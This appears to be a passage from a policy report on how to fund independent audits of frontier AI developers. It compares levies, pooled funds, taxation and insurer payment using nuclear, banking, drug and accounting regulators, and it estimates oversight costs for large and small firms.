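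*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Even a modest rule could make a large difference. Suppose a developer had to give the Under Secretary written reasons for replacing its IVO, and this raised the chance of renewal after a harsh report from 0.5 to 0.8. The cost to the IVO of an honest report would fall from $4 million to $1 million. Back-checking 20 percent of reports would then deter even an IVO with a single client from lying, because lying would cost it an average of $1.8 million.

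## Other ways to pay for oversight

If a developer pays for its audit but does not control it, someone else has to choose the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract, and that work needs funding. Whoever provides the funding can usually withhold it, so every way of paying for oversight leaves some bias.

### Five designs

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who can cut the money | Bias that remains | Who has used it |
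|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment with safeguards | The developer, within rules | The developer | Auditors fear losing the client | American listed companies |
| Pooled fund of developers' fees | The regulator | The regulator, by setting fees too low | Auditors want to please the regulator | The Gujarat experiment; English councils |
| Industry levy for a public inspectorate | The agency, which uses its own staff | The legislature or a supervising agency | The agency needs the industry to keep paying | US nuclear and bank regulators |
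| General taxation | The agency | The legislature | Politicians can press for a convenient result | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Payment by insurers or customers | Whoever pays | Whoever pays | The payer cares mostly about its own losses | Boiler insurers; clothing brands |

Donors and developers fund most AI assessment organizations today, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It calls for progress towards other funding models by the end of 2026 but doesn't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

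With a pooled fund, the regulator has to set fees high enough to pay for proper audits. In England, a central company appoints auditors for nearly all local councils, collects the fees and pays the audit firms. A government-commissioned review by Tony Redmond found in 2020 that fees were at least 25 percent too low for the work required. By the deadline in September 2023, auditors had signed off the latest accounts of only five of 467 local bodies. Low fees were one of several causes of the delays, but the case shows that auditors who are independent of their clients can still fail to finish audits on time.

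### Fees from nuclear plants and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) describes how a large regulator funds itself through fees. By law, the agency must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. Its 2026 budget is $971.5 million, of which it must collect $818.8 million in fees. About 77 percent of that comes from fixed annual fees, and the rest from charges for specific services, such as licensing reviews, mostly at $337 an hour. An operating power reactor's annual fee is about $5.9 million, including a charge for spent fuel, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

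Fixed fees suit oversight better than hourly ones because the agency earns the same whether an inspection is long or short. Hourly rates can also rise as an agency shrinks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised its hourly rate from $318 mainly because it expected to have about 121 fewer people doing direct work, so its overhead had to be spread over fewer hours. Since August 2026, the NRC has also capped its charges for reviews that end in a safety evaluation. The cap makes bills more predictable for applicants, but the agency may be unable to charge them for extra hours spent on a difficult application.

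Bank supervision shows the risk of letting firms choose which regulator they pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks fees based on their assets. Until 2011, some lenders could instead choose the Office of Thrift Supervision, which fees also funded, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of the thrift office's revenue. The office found serious problems at the bank for years but did little about them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. The economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela have also found evidence that American bank regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees.

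This problem would be worse for an AI regulator. If five developers paid equal fees and the regulator withdrew one developer's licence, it could lose a fifth of its income. The law should therefore keep the fee payable during a suspension and spread any later shortfall across the remaining developers. The Federal Reserve goes further by charging the largest banking groups for their supervision but passing the money to the Treasury, so its own budget doesn't depend on what they pay.

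### The levy behind the American accounting board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors' work. A levy pays for its inspections, while listed companies still hire their own auditors. An AI regulator could likewise use a levy to fund back-checks, even if developers kept control of the main audit.

The PCAOB's levy is $306.0 million in 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. No single company pays enough to threaten the board's budget, an advantage that an AI regulator funded by five large developers would not have.

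The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can threaten the funding of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) because it must approve the board's budget and levy. For 2026, the budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million, the levy by 18.4 percent, and the board chair's pay by 52 percent. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins called control of the budget an important check on the board's power over audit firms and likened the levy to a tax on public companies. The comparison is reasonable because companies can't refuse to pay, but whoever controls an inspectorate's budget also influences how strict it is. In June 2026, the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control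 Rules*. Nothing shows that the budget cuts caused this proposal, but it would also reduce scrutiny of auditors.

The accounting board's legal position is also weaker than its separate funding suggests. In 2010 the Supreme Court left the board in place but let the SEC remove its members at will, as PolicyRisk recounts. The Court assumed then that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, while a second ruling preserved it for the Federal Reserve's governors. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes both rulings. The president can therefore probably remove SEC commissioners at will, and they can remove the board's members.

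The dissent in *Slaughter* warned that the ruling would affect "dozens" of agencies, according to Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal* (2026). A new AI regulator would probably be among them, even if Congress copied the Federal Reserve's methods of supervision. Paying the regulator's staff from fees would not stop a president from replacing its leaders.

### Did drug companies' fees change decisions?

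Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Industry fees cover roughly two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving it.

The industry's influence comes from the terms negotiated along with the fees. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found that the typical approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Patients got useful drugs sooner, and much of the speedup came from hiring more reviewers.

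The evidence on safety is mixed. The Government Accountability Office compared new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began with those approved in the eight years after. The share later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 to 3.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times higher odds of a later safety withdrawal than drugs approved at other times. That estimate was very uncertain because there were few withdrawals, and FDA researchers disputed the data. The study also measured the effect of deadlines, which a legislature could impose on a tax-funded agency too.

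The lesson for AI is to keep the fee separate from any promise about review speed. If a regulator must negotiate with five developers every few years or lose most of its staff, it will find it hard to refuse a deadline too short for a proper review.

### When a legislature can starve the overseer

Tax funding removes the need to bargain with industry, but it exposes oversight to budget fights. During the American government shutdown of 2018 and 2019, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, but it suspended routine food inspections, which taxes paid for. Congress can also limit separate funding. In 2025 it lowered the cap on what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve, from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

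AI testing already depends on government budget decisions. The American testing centre has a budget of $10 million, while the draft Great American AI Act implies roughly $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would do less to secure the money. Developers' fees would cover registration, but the bill does not extend them to licensing and supervising IVOs, so Congress would apparently have to pay for that work out of the yearly budget.

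A small budget does the most damage when a missed evaluation deadline counts as approval. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a government evaluation before developers release the most capable models. If the government missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could then weaken the requirement by underfunding the evaluators. Instead of automatic permission, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension, which is much safer.

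A levy can protect a regulator's budget better if the statute sets a formula for several years and lets the regulator keep a reserve. A regulator with yearly costs of $40 million and a reserve of $20 million could absorb a 25 percent funding cut for two years before having to dismiss anyone. The legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

### ARI's safeguards for private verifiers

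ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Private firms would enter in stages, one area of risk at a time:

- In the second phase, the government and an accredited IVO chosen by the developer would each examine the developer.
- In the third phase, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another.
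- In every phase, the government would still conduct some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

Under ARI's proposal, developers' fees would reach the IVOs through a fund run by the regulator. The proposal would cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate IVOs and government teams, and limit moves between examiners and developers. It would also reduce IVOs' protection from lawsuits as the public came to rely on them more, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give them broad immunity from the start.

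The fund would not stop a developer from replacing its chosen IVO after a harsh report, so the assigned IVO is the more important safeguard. In the earlier example of five audit firms, the developer hired the weakest, which had a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden fault. If the government also assigned one of the other four at random, the chance that at least one of the two firms found the fault would rise to 76 percent.

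Under ARI's plan, a large difference between the two reports would prompt a review. But honest firms will often disagree. If each has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular fault, there is a 48 percent chance that only one of them will find it. The regulator should therefore look for patterns across many reports. With five developers and five areas of risk, each round would produce 25 pairs of reports. If the assigned firms reported serious weaknesses in 15 cases and the chosen firms in only seven, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

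American banking has a similar arrangement, in which state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They attributed the gap partly to differences in resources and in how much weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions, and found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. A gap between two examiners' ratings is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that either examiner is corrupt.

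ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force a review, but it would also give the industry a set date to prepare for in lobbying for weaker rules. ARI also calls for dedicated funding for government examiners without saying where the money should come from.

### Can a revenue cap work with five developers?

In other industries, auditors often treat 10 or 15 percent of yearly fees as the point at which one client threatens their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that AI auditors could stay below these levels, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that works only for the five large developers, and earns the same from each, still gets 20 percent of its fees from each. If one developer pays twice as much as each of the others, its share is 33 percent.

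An auditor can meet a lower cap only by earning money elsewhere. The table assumes that its frontier clients all pay the same.

| Frontier clients | Share from each with no other work | Other work needed for a 15 percent cap | Other work needed for a 10 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 percent | 85 percent of revenue | 90 percent of revenue |
| Three | 33 percent | 55 percent | 70 percent |
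| Five | 20 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

A strict cap would therefore favour large accounting and consulting firms over specialists who do little except study dangerous models. It would also conflict with rotation, because an auditor with five clients paying equal fees would, after leaving one, get 25 percent of its revenue from each of the other four. A low percentage also does not guarantee independence, as Arthur Andersen's conduct over Enron showed. ARI does not name a figure, saying only that the cap should suit the size of the market.

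A better cap would count only the income that a developer can take away. If the government assigns half of an auditor's work and pays for it from the fund, and the auditor serves all five developers equally, each developer controls only 10 percent of the auditor's revenue. A 15 percent cap would then be workable, and it would encourage auditors to accept government assignments.

The government could also do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for public staff, and that five or so developers don't create that much work. A public team could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent of the developers, but its independence from politicians would still need protection.

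### Insurers and customers

Insurers have paid for inspections since the nineteenth century, when American boiler insurers began sending engineers to find weak boilers before they exploded. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that insurers have a natural reason to hire auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money.

Having insurers pay for audits works best for common, moderate losses. Suppose the example assistant's developer has $100 million of insurance cover, and an audit reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The audit prevents $10 million of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only $100,000, so the insurer would not pay $1 million for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, which leaves them no reason to pay for an audit.

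Business customers would benefit from knowing about faults, but each would prefer another customer to pay for the audits. They also have little reason to look for harm to people who are not their own clients. Insurers and large customers can usefully ask for audits beyond those a regulator requires, but neither should decide whether an audit takes place.

### What oversight of the example assistant would cost

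The budget below follows the monitoring and review plans described earlier. An NRC employee who does direct work bills about 1,481 hours a year at $337 an hour, which comes to about $500,000 including overhead. For comparison, the PCAOB's personnel costs are about $334,000 per employee, based on figures in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
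|---|---|---|
| Reviews and surprise audits | One full review at $1 million and five narrow ones at $300,000 (assumed) | $2.5 million |
| Back-checks | A fifth of that work repeated (assumed) | $0.5 million |
| Readers | 2,500 conversations a day, read by 14 people at $150,000 each (assumed) | $2.1 million |
| Regulator's staff | Four people (assumed) at $500,000 | $2.0 million |
| Classifier | 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation at $0.10 per million (assumed) | $0.7 million |
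| Developer's own staff | Five people to answer auditors and maintain logs, at $500,000 (assumed) | $2.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$10.3 million** |

This is about half of 1 percent of the developer's $2 billion revenue, or under a third of a cent per conversation. AI specialists may cost a regulator more than nuclear inspectors do, but even if its four employees cost $1 million each, the total would be only 0.6 percent of revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that continuous outside monitoring at the two highest assurance levels could add several million dollars a year.

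A nuclear operator pays a larger share of its revenue for oversight. If a large reactor sells about 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each, its annual Nuclear Regulatory Commission fee is about 1.8 percent of its revenue. A developer as large as the one in the assistant example could hardly argue that it can't afford oversight.

### A firm a hundredth the size

A firm with $20 million in revenue and 100,000 conversations a day could make that argument. Its classifier would cost only about $7,000 a year, but most of its other costs would be nearly as high as a large firm's. Auditors would need about as long to examine its safeguards, and a random sample would have to be just as big to give the same precision. Under the same rules, the small firm would pay about $8 million a year, or 40 percent of its revenue.

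Mitch and colleagues, who studied seven American security regimes, recommend matching requirements to a firm's risk and capacity. For the small firm, the regulator could require one limited audit a year at $300,000, have readers check 200 conversations a day, and split its four staff among ten such firms. If the firm also assigned one employee to the work, the total would be about $1.2 million, or 6 percent of revenue. The smaller sample would take longer to reveal a new kind of failure, but at 20 failures per million, this firm would have two failures a day, compared with the example assistant's 200.

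Firms could also share the cost of oversight through a levy based on revenue. For example, a regulator that oversees five firms the size of the example assistant's developer and ten small ones could use the levy to pay for the audits, back-checks, readers and its own staff.

| | Each firm pays its own outside costs | Levy of 0.42 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $7.1 million | $8.4 million |
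| Small developer | $730,000 | $84,000 |

The levy would cost each large developer an extra 0.06 percent of revenue. A small developer would spend about 3 percent of revenue on oversight, including its own employee and classifier. Taxpayers could cover part of the remainder, as they do for some nuclear firms. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not charging small entities for $10.4 million of its costs, and it charges developers of advanced reactors less than half its normal hourly rate for some work.

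Revenue is a poor basis for charging a laboratory that sells nothing. A start-up that spent $100 million on training last year could have a dangerous model and pay no levy. The regulator could instead base the levy on revenue or training costs, whichever is higher. At the same 0.42 percent rate, this start-up would pay $420,000.

Size thresholds can exempt small firms, but they impose a sudden cost on a firm that outgrows them. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audit requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. A regulator could phase in the charge over three years while applying the safety requirements in full from the start, since a new firm's model can be as dangerous as an established one's.
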